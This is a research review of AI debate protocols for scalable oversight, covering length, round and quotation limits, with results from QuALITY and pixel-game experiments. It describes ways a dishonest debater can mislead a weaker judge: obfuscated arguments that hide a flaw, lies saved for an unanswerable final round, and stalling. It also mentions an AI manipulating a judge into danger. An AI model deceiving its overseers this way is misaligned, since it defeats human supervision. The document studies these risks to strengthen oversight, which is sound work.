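# Length, turn and quote limits in AI debate protocols and what experiments show about them

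## What debate protocols limit and how the experiments are set up

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions the supervisor could not answer alone. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either reads the exchange and picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train systems that may come to know far more than the people who rate their answers. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's errors. Whether the game favours the truth depends on their central claim, which they call empirical, that lying in it is harder than refuting a lie.

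In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead, giving one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, to see whether being right helps. The debater with the correct answer is called the honest debater and the other the dishonest debater, regardless of what either system would have answered on its own. A round consists of one contribution from each debater, written simultaneously or in sequence.

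Debates need some limits because the full case for an answer includes every point, every objection to it and every reply to the objection, which form a tree of arguments too large for any judge to read. Irving and colleagues therefore show the judge a single path through the tree. Experiments also need limits because, in most of them, the debaters have a text that the judge cannot see. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, point out that the debaters could reveal the whole text if the debate were endless. The experiment would then no longer test whether debate helps a judge who hasn't read the text.

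The first debate experiment varied a limit of this kind. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debaters, played by a search program, saw an image that the judge, an image classifier, could not see. Each debater claimed a digit, and then they took turns revealing one pixel until the judge had seen four or six. They could not falsify pixels but could choose misleading ones. From random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 48.2% of the time with four and 59.4% with six. Debate raised these figures to 85.2% and 88.9% when the dishonest debater had to commit to one false digit before play began. When the dishonest debater could change its claim during play, the honest one won only 59.7% of games with four pixels and 74.4% with six. The two extra pixels therefore added less than four percentage points with the commitment rule and almost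 fifteen without it. The comparison is imperfect because each pixel limit had its own separately trained judge, and revealing pixels is very different from arguing in English.

Debate accuracy also needs a baseline for comparison. Michael and colleagues introduced the usual one, consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks questions. As in debate, the expert is equally likely to be assigned the right or the wrong answer, but there is no opponent. They designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If raters cannot tell a true answer from a plausible one, the method rewards plausibility. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) call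 consultancy a likely weak baseline, which debate may beat too easily, because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. They would consider it stronger evidence if debate clearly beat a judge who answers without help.

### The hidden-text task

Debate is meant for judges assessing systems more intelligent than they are, but such systems were hard to find in 2018. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, so that greater knowledge stands in for greater intelligence. Most of the experiments relevant to length do this with one dataset, QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test that Pang and colleagues published in 2022. It consists of multiple-choice questions on long documents. Debate researchers mostly use its science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books. The median story used in *Debating with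 More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) is about 7,000 tokens long, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

Each question comes with four possible answers, of which the experimenters keep the correct one and the best distractor, the wrong answer that the dataset's annotators found most tempting. The debaters read the story, while the judge sees only the question, the two answers, the arguments, and any passages the debaters quote. Software marks each quoted passage that it finds word for word in the story. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time answered correctly but fewer than half of those with 45 seconds did, so the evidence is in the text but readers who skim will usually miss it.

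This task suits debate experiments partly because prior knowledge is nearly useless. The stories are obscure fiction, and in 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The wrong answer is also defensible, because a long story nearly always contains a few sentences that seem to support it. Khan and colleagues found that on many other datasets a model told to defend a false answer would often concede, which they attributed to training that favours honesty. A debater that concedes gives the judge the answer and makes the protocol look better than it is.

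Another reason is that debate worked on this task but mostly failed on others. In earlier trials by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters arguing before a GPT-4 judge with the same information did worse on nine of ten benchmarks than a model that simply answered. Claude 2, a weaker judge, did not benefit from GPT-4 debaters either. So researchers developed the field's most-used limits on the task where they already knew debate helped.

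Kenton and colleagues object that the judge's handicap is artificial. Future systems will probably outdo people in reasoning as well as in access to documents, and a quotation cannot give a judge the ability to follow a proof. In this task, a word limit also restricts how much of the hidden story can reach the judge, so an experiment that changes one usually changes the other.

### Five different limits

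"Debate length" can mean any of five quantities, and two studies that agree on one may differ on the rest.

The most familiar limit caps the length of a single turn, in words or characters. A separate limit on the number of rounds determines whether debaters can answer objections. The turn limit multiplied by the number of rounds and the number of debaters gives the maximum transcript length, which doesn't show much about the debate on its own. For two debaters, three rounds of 150 words and one round of 450 both allow 900 words in total, but in the single simultaneous round neither can reply to the other. A quote limit caps how much verified text a debater may show in a turn. Without one, quotations count toward the word limit, and debaters can divide it between argument and evidence as they like. Protocols also differ in who ends the debate. The experimenter usually fixes the number of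 rounds in advance, but Michael and colleagues let the judge decide, with a small score penalty for each extra round.

The table below includes a few more studies. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, ran an early experiment on QuALITY with one written argument for each answer, then a two-turn version the same year. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained debaters through self-play. The two studies from 2026 hide no text from the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, staged debates about little-known scientific and technological developments before 507 people and a range of language models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming problems and logic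 puzzles, and loosened the debate format by replacing the two opponents with a proposer and a critic who is free to agree.

| Study | Debaters | Turns each | Length per turn | Quotation per turn | Whole transcript | Who ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | search program | 2 or 3 | 1 pixel | 1 pixel | 4 or 6 pixels | fixed |
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022, single turn | people | 1 | 500 characters | 1–3 snippets of 250 characters | | fixed |
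| Parrish and colleagues, 2022, two turns | people | 2 | | | | |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | people; GPT-4 | no fixed number | 750 characters | 250 characters | | judge |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | language models | 3 | 150 words | | 900 words | fixed |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | language models | 3 | 150 words | | | fixed |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | models trained by self-play | | | | | |
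| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 100 words | | | fixed |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | language models | 2, after an answer | | | | fixed |

A study with an empty cell may still have had a limit. The studies also differ in their tasks, debaters and judges, so comparing the numbers in a column does not isolate the effect of the limits.

In the pixel game every statement is a piece of evidence, so the length limit is also the quote limit. Parrish and colleagues allowed more quoted text than argument. Their 250-character limit must apply to each snippet, since the three snippets on one side of their printed example total roughly 600 characters, more than the 500 allowed for the argument. Their judges could also open the story for 90 seconds, so access to the text was limited but not fully blocked. Michael and colleagues instead restricted quotation to at most a third of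 a turn, which lets two debaters reveal up to 1.8% of an average story in each round. Their sessions had no fixed end but averaged about 1,000 words, close to the 900 that Khan and colleagues later imposed.

The limits on the consultant affect how far one can trust a comparison between debate and consultancy. A consultant speaks alone, so under equal caps the judge hears half as much argument as in a debate. Michael et al. and Khan et al. both doubled the consultant's allowance to compensate. Kenton et al. gave consultants and debaters the same 150 words a turn, so over three rounds the judge saw at most 450 words of expert argument in consultancy and 900 in debate. Some of debate's lead in their results could come from the extra material, and their main comparison doesn't show how much.

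### The design and headline results of Khan and colleagues

Khan and colleagues ran most of the direct tests of length, rounds and quotation, and their basic setup is the reference point for the others. In their main experiments, both debaters are copies of GPT-4-Turbo. They write at the same time for three rounds, each seeing only what the other wrote in earlier rounds. Each can plan in a scratchpad that neither the judge nor the opponent can see.

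A procedure called best-of-16 selects each argument from sixteen drafts written by the model. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, prompted much like a judge and without access to the story, estimates how likely it would be to side with each draft against a stock one-line reply from the opponent. The draft with the highest score goes into the transcript. This procedure substitutes for training and takes less compute. It selects only for persuasiveness and doesn't use the correct answer.

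Debate and consultancy transcripts are both capped at 900 words. Debate has three rounds of two arguments, each up to 150 words, and consultancy has three arguments of up to 300 words each. Khan and colleagues chose these limits to hold the quantity of information constant, and because model judges tend to prefer longer arguments. Judges read less than this, because the prompts asked debaters for about 100 words a turn and GPT-4-Turbo kept close to that. A typical debate probably ran to about 600 words.

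The judges were people and language models, the strongest of which was GPT-4-Turbo. Of the 30 people recruited, 21 passed a screening based on how well they agreed with one another and how good their explanations were. They gave 953 judgments on 47 questions in the final test. Some read a finished transcript, and others could question the debaters after each round. Being able to question the debaters made no difference to their accuracy in debate.

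With debate, model judges chose the correct answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%. With consultancy, the figures were 54% and 78%. With no help, they were 48% and 60%, where guessing between two answers would give 50%. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when given the full story, so debate closed about 63% of the gap between model judges with no help and a model with the full story.

The main figures for model judges come from only 47 questions, so a handful of stories could shift them by several points. A repeat on 400 questions again put debate ahead of consultancy for every model judge, which supports the ranking but not the exact gap. For human judges, debate's advantage over consultancy was clear with finished transcripts (p = 0.001) but only just met the conventional 0.05 threshold when judges could ask questions (p = 0.048). The 60% for unaided people comes from a separate batch of 24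 questions.

The QuALITY figures also come from 2023 and 2024 models. The 2026 studies use newer debaters, including Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their judges see the whole task, so their results cannot be used to update the QuALITY figures.

### Judge accuracy and honest advantage

A limit may change how often the judge is right and how much a debater gains from arguing for the correct answer. These two effects are worth measuring separately.

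Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. In consultancy, Khan and colleagues run every question twice, once with the consultant arguing for each answer, and average the results. In debate, they measure accuracy with two copies of the same model, one assigned the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. The judge is right exactly when the honest copy wins, so judge accuracy equals the honest debater's win rate. This would be true of any two debaters if exactly one had the correct answer, but using copies also makes them equally skilled. If a strong model defended the correct answer against a weak one, high accuracy might only reflect the difference in skill.

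Honest advantage is how much better a debater does with the correct answer than with the wrong one. Khan and colleagues express it in Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to turn wins and losses into a score of relative strength. They hold a tournament between different debaters and fit two ratings to each, one for the debates in which it argued for the correct answer and one for those in which it argued for the wrong answer. The honest advantage, d, is the correct rating minus the incorrect one. Elo ratings are built to predict win rates, and for a model that debates its own copy the predicted rate for the honest side is

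1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An honest advantage of zero predicts an accuracy of 50%, 100 points predict 64%, and 200 points predict 76%. The headline result for model judges therefore corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points. The two measures can still diverge in practice because Khan and colleagues estimate the ratings and the accuracies on different sets of questions.

Kenton and colleagues define the advantage in the same way but divide by 500 where the formula above has 400. The same 76% would take 250 points on their scale, so the two papers' ratings are not comparable point for point. They also rated their debaters on opening arguments alone, so the ratings don't measure the effect of further rounds. Elasky and colleagues use a different measure. Their judge labels one proposed answer as right or wrong, and they score the labels with macro-F1, which averages over the two kinds of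 answer so that a judge can't score well by agreeing with everything.

A third number, the aggregate Elo rating, pools a debater's results on both sides. It measures persuasiveness, so it can rise without the correct answer becoming more likely to win. For example, if longer arguments win more often whichever answer they support, a debater with a generous word limit will get a higher rating. But its honest advantage and the accuracy of a judge who hears two copies of it argue at equal length may not change.

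## The case for short debates of fixed length

The original argument for short debates is that most long arguments are long because they cover many separate points, while two good opponents need to settle only one. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on holiday, in which Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither brings up Bali's beaches, the Alaskan summer or Hawaii, which a full comparison would include. If Alice had used her second turn to switch to Hawaii, she would have lost, because she would have given up defending Alaska against Bali.

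### One path through the tree

These four statements are one path through the tree of possible arguments. The path is evidence about the whole tree if both debaters make the strongest available move at every turn. Alice would have raised a better objection to Bali than the passport if one existed, so the judge can assume that the objections nobody raised would have failed.

A short debate works only if a debater can win by refuting a single point, however many the opponent has made. Judges of competitive debating, by contrast, penalise speakers who leave points unanswered. Under that rule, each side would have to answer everything, and the debate would expand into the full tree of arguments. Irving and colleagues worry that judges may find the single-refutation rule unintuitive. If Bob makes one moving point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge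 may still believe the moving one. The rule also works poorly for conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. In those cases, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it.

Some arguments seem long because each step depends on the one before, or because there is a great deal to count. Debaters can shorten these by repeatedly splitting the disputed claim in half. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below about a million, and gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and after 20 splits they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and whether that one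 number is prime. Doubling the range would add only one more exchange.

The general version of this result comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Alice wins with optimal play if

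∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, she has an opening statement x₀ that lets her respond to whatever Bob says, turn by turn, until H accepts her answer. If the number of statements can also grow polynomially with the length of the question, such debates can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Without debaters, the same judge could solve only the problems in P, which most complexity theorists think is a far smaller class.

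"Short" therefore means short compared with an exponentially large tree. The theorem does not support a cap of three rounds for every question. With any fixed number of statements, debate reaches only one level of a hierarchy of classes within PSPACE, and reaching all of PSPACE requires longer debates for longer questions. Even for a claim about the average of a large dataset, the number of exchanges grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

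The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge applies H without error. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. Their practical case for keeping debates short concerns human judges. In theory, it would be enough for a judge to understand only three statements at a time out of a hundred, but they expect that people judging this way could make more mistakes. They also want individual statements to be short for security. One short sentence is unlikely to manipulate a judge into doing something dangerous, so an AI attempting this would need several, and its opponent could expose the attempt between them.

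Whatever the limit, some questions will be too hard to settle within it. Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that the question is one of these, and the opponent could then win by settling it within the limit. Debaters in the QuALITY experiments can't make this argument, because each must defend an assigned answer and the judge must choose one of those answers.

### Precommitment in the pixel game

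Irving and colleagues tried the idea in the pixel game described earlier. The large gains in accuracy depended on precommitment, the rule that the liar must name its false digit before either side reveals anything.

The researchers trained a neural network judge on digits with only four or six randomly chosen nonzero pixels showing, and then left it unchanged. With precommitment, each debater had to claim a digit in advance and keep to it, and the judge chose whichever of the two claimed digits it scored higher. For each image, the search program played nine games, one for every possible false digit, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies succeeded.

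Without precommitment, the judge chose among all ten digits, and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. A liar could first make a 4 look like a 9, then switch to a 7 if the honest debater revealed a pixel that ruled out the 9. The honest debater won much less often than with precommitment because it had to guard against nine false digits with two or three pixels.

Precommitment also removed most of the advantage of moving last. With four pixels and no precommitment, the honest debater won 68.4% of games when it revealed the final pixel but only 51.0% when the liar did. With precommitment, it won 86.7% and 83.8%, respectively.

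Irving and colleagues use this to illustrate why short debates can work. When a debater declares its argument in advance, the other side has fewer possibilities to answer and so needs fewer moves. The written debates on QuALITY have only part of this protection, because assigned answers commit each debater to a conclusion but not to an argument. A debater whose reading of one passage fails can still turn to another passage in the next round.

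The pixel limit restricts evidence, and the debaters say nothing apart from naming a digit, so the experiment cannot show how many words or rounds of argument a judge should hear. Irving and colleagues also played an informal game in which two people looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog and could talk to the judge freely, but each could reveal only one pixel in the whole debate. They found it extremely difficult to lie, at least among people who knew how to play. If a player described a pixel falsely, an opponent who knew this could reveal the pixel to prove it, and not revealing it amounted to admitting the description was true. They concluded that the one-pixel limit was not a serious constraint and that what mattered was the length of the debate and whether the judge could follow it. They give no win rates for this game, so it only suggests that a tight limit on evidence can work when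 debaters can speak freely.

### Obfuscated arguments

A short debate can find the fault in a long argument only if one of the debaters knows where to look. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that human debaters often didn't know. They ran debates with people as both debaters and judges, including many on physics problems. A dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong. They call this an obfuscated argument.

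Their recipe for constructing one starts with an answer that the debater has to defend. The debater looks for a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to help the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater argues for the claim and repeats the procedure many times. If the answer is wrong, some of the claims will be false, but together the claims can still support the answer. The debater doesn't know which ones are false, so questioning the debater won't reveal them.

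Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example using RSA-2048, a number that quick tests show is not prime but that is too large to factor in practice. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X, and is therefore prime. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't reliably say which, because anyone who could do so here and at every further split could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes, but they found the physics arguments harder to tell from honest ones.

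If one step in a thousand is wrong and the debaters choose their path at random, about one debate in a thousand will end at the flaw. In the others, the judge checks a step, finds it correct and sides with the dishonest debater. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if random checking would expose it if it were wrong. The argument must therefore either have few enough steps for a search to cover or be robust enough that only a large number of errors would overturn its conclusion.

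A length limit helps if it applies to the whole argument, including the steps that nobody debates. A debater who has to set out every step in 150 words cannot hide an error among a thousand other steps. A limit on the transcript alone does not prevent this. In the prime-counting debate, 20 exchanges replaced a million checks, and a liar can use the same compression to hide most of an argument. Capping the whole argument would stop the liar, but it would also give up the main benefit of the tree, that a short debate can settle a very long argument.

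A limit on the whole argument also excludes honest arguments that need many steps. Barnes and Christiano drew up some for their physics problems, and two of them had around 30 claims each with less than half of the tree filled in. The largest disagreement at the end of any branch was between about 100% and 96% confidence, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. An expert may reach the answer quickly using concepts from long experience, but a lay judge needs those concepts broken down into many small steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the same point about AI systems, whose computation may be short while the version people can judge is too long to write out.

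Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscation to be a significant problem in their hidden-text debates. This is somewhat reassuring about short debates on QuALITY, but probably not about tasks that need long chains of reasoning. A question about a story tends to depend on a few passages, and an honest debater who has read the whole story can usually point to the one the opponent has misread.

### Formal bounds on rounds and on reading

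*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol meant to keep debates short without requiring the honest side to find a hidden flaw. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into a small number, q, of subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. After d rounds, a human judges what remains. If the prover has hidden one flaw and cannot find it herself, the estimator can give every subclaim a 1/q chance of being false. The prover could gain only by showing where that estimate is badly wrong, which she cannot do.

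The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the argument's full length. With eight subclaims a round, five rounds would cover an argument of about 33,000 steps. An honest prover is guaranteed a minimum expected payoff if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims rarely change the conclusion. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion of a stable argument changes with probability at most ρε, for some fixed number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when in fact two-thirds do, for which ρ is 4. The worst case is a chain of q steps that must all hold, for which ρ is q, so the protocol offers no advantage for a long mathematical proof. A prover with only unstable arguments loses on average even if she is right, which the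 researchers accept as the safer error.

Neither assumption is necessary against a dishonest prover. For any such prover, some estimator limits her average payoff while using not much more computing power than she does. This result concerns the incentives in training and does not guarantee a correct verdict in every debate. Training may also take roughly ρ^d debates before the payoffs become informative. With a ρ of 4 and five rounds, that would be about 1,000 debates, compared with 33,000 if the opponent picked subclaims at random. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier preprint's definition of stability.

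Another way to save the judge's time is to let the debate run long and have the judge read very little of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach. Alice writes out the result of every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one step that doesn't follow. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three values, the output of that step and its two inputs. For a computation of m steps, the judge reads at most log₂(m) + 3 bits, or about 23 when m is a million. No protocol could do much better, because a judge must read at least about log₂(n) bits whenever the answer depends on all n bits of the input.

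Alice's transcript in this debate is a million bits long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a limit on length. If a judge reads ℓ bits, a debate of at most 2^ℓ rounds is enough, with each debater writing one bit a round. If the judge reads 23 bits, that still allows over eight million rounds, so their result is a better argument for limiting what the judge reads than for limiting what the debaters write. It also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the faulty step. In an obfuscated argument, a debater with limited computing power can't find that step. They leave open whether the bound holds for weaker debaters, and whether debates between real language models behave this way.

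### Three rounds and fixed word counts

Khan and colleagues had more practical reasons for their limits. Their debaters write simultaneously, so neither can answer the other in the first round. In the second round each can attack the opponent's opening argument, and in the third each can defend its own. They considered three rounds the fewest that allowed a reasonable amount of interaction, and three also left room for a judge to question the debaters twice. Their model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and they do not claim that three is best for accuracy.

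The word limits give each protocol the same allowance of text and guard against verbosity bias. Khan and colleagues had to enforce them by discarding drafts under 70 words or over 150, because the models did not reliably write to the requested length. Claude 2.1 sometimes overshot by 70 words.

Fixing the number of rounds also prevents the judge from stopping too early, a mistake that Michael and colleagues had seen their human judges make. In the holiday debate, for example, the judge may be sure of Bali after two statements, having forgotten about the passport, and just as sure of Alaska after three, not knowing about the expedited service. Irving and colleagues would therefore end a debate only when one side resigns because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind. A fixed number of rounds is a crude substitute, but researchers can check it by asking for the judge's opinion after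 each statement. If the last statement still changes the verdict, the debate was too short. Another drawback remains even with this check, since both debaters know in advance which statements nobody will be able to answer.

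## The case for open-ended debates in which the judge pays for length

The main argument against a fixed number of rounds is that nobody can answer the statements made in the last one. Michael and colleagues use this to help explain why their debates improved judge accuracy when the one- and two-turn debates of Parrish and colleagues, on the same dataset, had not. Debaters in the earlier experiments never had to defend a claim for long, because the exchange ended after one refutation at most. Another round was always possible in the later study, so debaters had to write as though the opponent would answer every claim.

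### The unanswered last turn

If both debaters know that the third round is the last, the dishonest debater can wait until then to give a false account of a passage, when the honest debater has no turn left to correct it. The judge could guard against this by ignoring anything new in the last round, but would then also have to ignore any new points from the honest debater, such as a rebuttal of a claim from round two.

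The threat of a reply can deter lying even if another round is far from certain. As an illustration, suppose a lie raises a debater's chance of winning by 20 percentage points if nobody answers it, and lowers it by 40 points if the opponent exposes it. If q is the probability of another round, lying pays only when

20(1 − q) > 40q

which means when q is below one third. In the last round of a fixed debate q is zero, so any lie that the judge might believe is worth telling.

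This reasoning assumes that q is independent of the lie, which is false when the judge decides when to stop. Judges tend to stop once they are convinced, so the most convincing lies are the least likely to get a reply. Debaters in the study could also see the judge's probabilities after each round, so they could guess that a judge at 95% was about to finish.

The argument depends only on debaters being unable to predict when the debate will end, so an experimenter could get the same effect by drawing the number of rounds at random and keeping it secret. Michael and colleagues had other reasons for letting the judge decide. In their pilot debates, the debaters took turns until both agreed to end, and the judge did not contribute. Debaters weren't sure whether they had refuted a point well enough, and opponents could bait them into arguing it again. Judges were sometimes left with basic confusions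 that neither side addressed. The debates also often ended too early, because the honest debater, who had read the story, overestimated how convincing the case looked to someone who hadn't. The resignation rule that Irving and colleagues proposed could have the same problem, since it also relies on debaters to know when the judge has heard enough.

### How a session runs

The judge reads the question and the two answers and gives each answer an initial probability. Both debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. Michael and colleagues made the openings simultaneous so that neither debater could frame the question for the other, and so that the dishonest debater would have to invent a story without first seeing the honest debater's.

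After the openings, the judge, debater A and debater B take turns in that order. On each turn, the judge can ask questions or say what a debater still has to prove. The judge then gives new probabilities and either ends the debate or continues it for another round. The judge sees the two new speeches only when both are finished, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay would have revealed who they were.

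Only the number of rounds is open-ended. Each turn is still capped at 750 characters, including quotations, or twice that for the consultant. In the pilots, debaters didn't always use the extra space when limits were longer, and shorter limits sometimes left too little room for a coherent argument.

Because the later turns are sequential, debater B can answer debater A within the same round, while A has to wait for the next one. B therefore has the last word when the judge stops the debate, though B doesn't know that at the time. It is unclear how much this matters. Carro and colleagues avoided sequential turns because one of their earlier studies had found that such turns can bias judges towards the second speaker, but Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between sequential and simultaneous turns.

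One of the transcripts that Michael and colleagues selected for publication shows what a judge can gain by continuing a debate. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian agent in a story called *The Cool War*, sells small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge put 70% on the wrong answer, having missed that the honest debater's evidence mentioned arms. The judge asked both sides for more evidence and, after the second round, put 60% on the correct answer. In the third round, the honest debater showed that Pashkov had taken an invoice from the Cubans and planted it in a stolen car, and the judge finished with 99% on the correct answer. On the same question, a judge who questioned a human consultant got the answer wrong.

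### What another round costs

The judge's score at the end of a debate is

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability that the judge puts on the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is zero. A judge who gives the correct answer 50% gets −1 before the penalty, and one who gives it only 5% gets −4.3, so confident mistakes are very expensive. Judges get the highest expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. In the debate about Pashkov, the last two rounds cost the judge 0.1 and raised the logarithmic part of the score by about 1.7.

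A judge who is still in the middle of a debate doesn't know which answer is correct, and has to decide from the expected score. For a calibrated judge, one who is right 80% of the time when reporting 80%, this depends on the uncertainty that remains. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The result is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. When the judge is 80% confident, the uncertainty is 0.72 bits and the expected score before the penalty is −0.72. Another round adds a penalty of 0.05, so it is worthwhile only if the judge expects it to bring the uncertainty below 0.67 bits, which corresponds to about 82% or 83% confidence.

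Another round may strengthen or weaken the current favourite, and its value depends on how far it is likely to move the judge in either direction. A calibrated judge does not expect to become more confident in the favourite on average, because a judge who expected that would already have moved to the higher figure. If the round is equally likely to leave the judge at 90% or 70%, it cuts expected uncertainty by 0.047 bits, which is slightly too little to justify the round. If the two possibilities are 91% and 69%, it cuts 0.057 bits, which is enough.

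An undecided judge needs a larger change in confidence to make another round worthwhile. From 50%, a round has to bring the judge to the equivalent of about 63%, but from 90% it only has to reach about 91.5%. Above roughly 99.4%, no further round can raise the judge's expected score, because the remaining uncertainty is less than the 0.05 bits deducted for a round. Michael and colleagues chose the penalty with a similar calculation, noting that a judge at 90% would gain from a round that added two percentage points. They thought this penalty would keep judges going until they were very confident or fairly sure that more debate wouldn't help.

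However, the calculation covers only the next round, and exposing a lie can take two rounds, one for the honest debater to question it and another for the liar to fail to defend it. A judge who asks only whether the next round will be worth 0.05 may therefore stop the debate too soon.

The penalty discourages judges from continuing a debate until they have seen most of the story. Members of the team have described the result as a trade-off between accuracy and efficiency. A persistent judge can question a consultant for as long as it takes to catch a lie, so comparing only final accuracy would leave out how much questioning the judge needed.

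Only the judge is penalized for length. A debater's score is the logarithm of the final probability the judge assigns to that debater's answer. If debaters were also penalized for each round, one who expected to lose could improve their score by losing sooner, perhaps by deliberately making a worse argument. Without that penalty, they always have a reason to keep trying. Doubling the judge's probability adds one bit to the score from any starting point, so going from 2% to 4% helps as much as going from 40% to 80%. Debaters still have to be concise, because the judge's penalty limits how long the judge is willing to continue.

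A dishonest debater may gain by stalling, because they score −1 if the judge gives up at 50% confidence but −4.3 if the judge ends at 95% confidence in the correct answer. Penalizing the judge for time makes giving up more attractive, which makes stalling more effective. Michael and colleagues would accept some of these stalemates, because a judge who reports low confidence has at least not been misled. This works only if judges know when to be unsure. The judges in their experiments were overconfident whenever they reported more than 90% confidence, and in human debates they were right only 88% of the time when they reported at least 95%.

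### Results

Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges between February and August 2023. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team and six were on the research team. GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant in some sessions, but the judges were always people. The table gives the results for all 413 sessions. Its character counts include only what the debaters or the consultant wrote, and the limit was 1,500 characters a round.

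| Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Mean rounds | Mean characters per round | Mean judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 1,319 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 1,004 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 1,188 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 926 | −1.16 |

With human experts, debate was ten percentage points more accurate than consultancy (p = 0.04). The difference was still barely significant after adjusting for which judges took part in which protocol (p = 0.0487). The researchers had expected this comparison to show the clearest effect, but they did not correct for their other comparisons, and a result this close to the 0.05 threshold would probably not have remained significant if they had.

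Debate also gave better scores. A judge who hears nothing and puts 50% on each answer scores −1, and human debate was the only protocol that beat this on average. Michael and colleagues attribute the poor scores elsewhere to the penalty for extra rounds, but for human consultancy the penalty explains at most part of the result. The penalty for four rounds is at most 0.20, and adding that back gives −1.04, which is still below −1. Consultancy judges were right 74% of the time, so they would have scored about −0.83 before the penalty if they had always reported 74% confidence. They scored lower because they were too confident when they were wrong.

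Debates were 1.3 rounds shorter on average, which accounts for only 0.065 of debate's 0.35 lead in the scores. Most of the lead comes from the judges' final probabilities.

Michael and colleagues report that debates were 68% as long as consultancies. This matches the ratio of rounds, 2.7 to 4.0, but debaters wrote more per round than consultants did. Multiplying mean rounds by mean characters per round gives about 3,560 characters for a debate and 4,020 for a consultancy, a ratio of nearly 89%. This is only an estimate, because the product of two averages need not equal the average length, but it suggests that debate reduced the number of rounds by about a third and the judge's reading by much less. Debates used 61% as much quoted evidence as consultancies, a larger reduction than in either rounds or reading.

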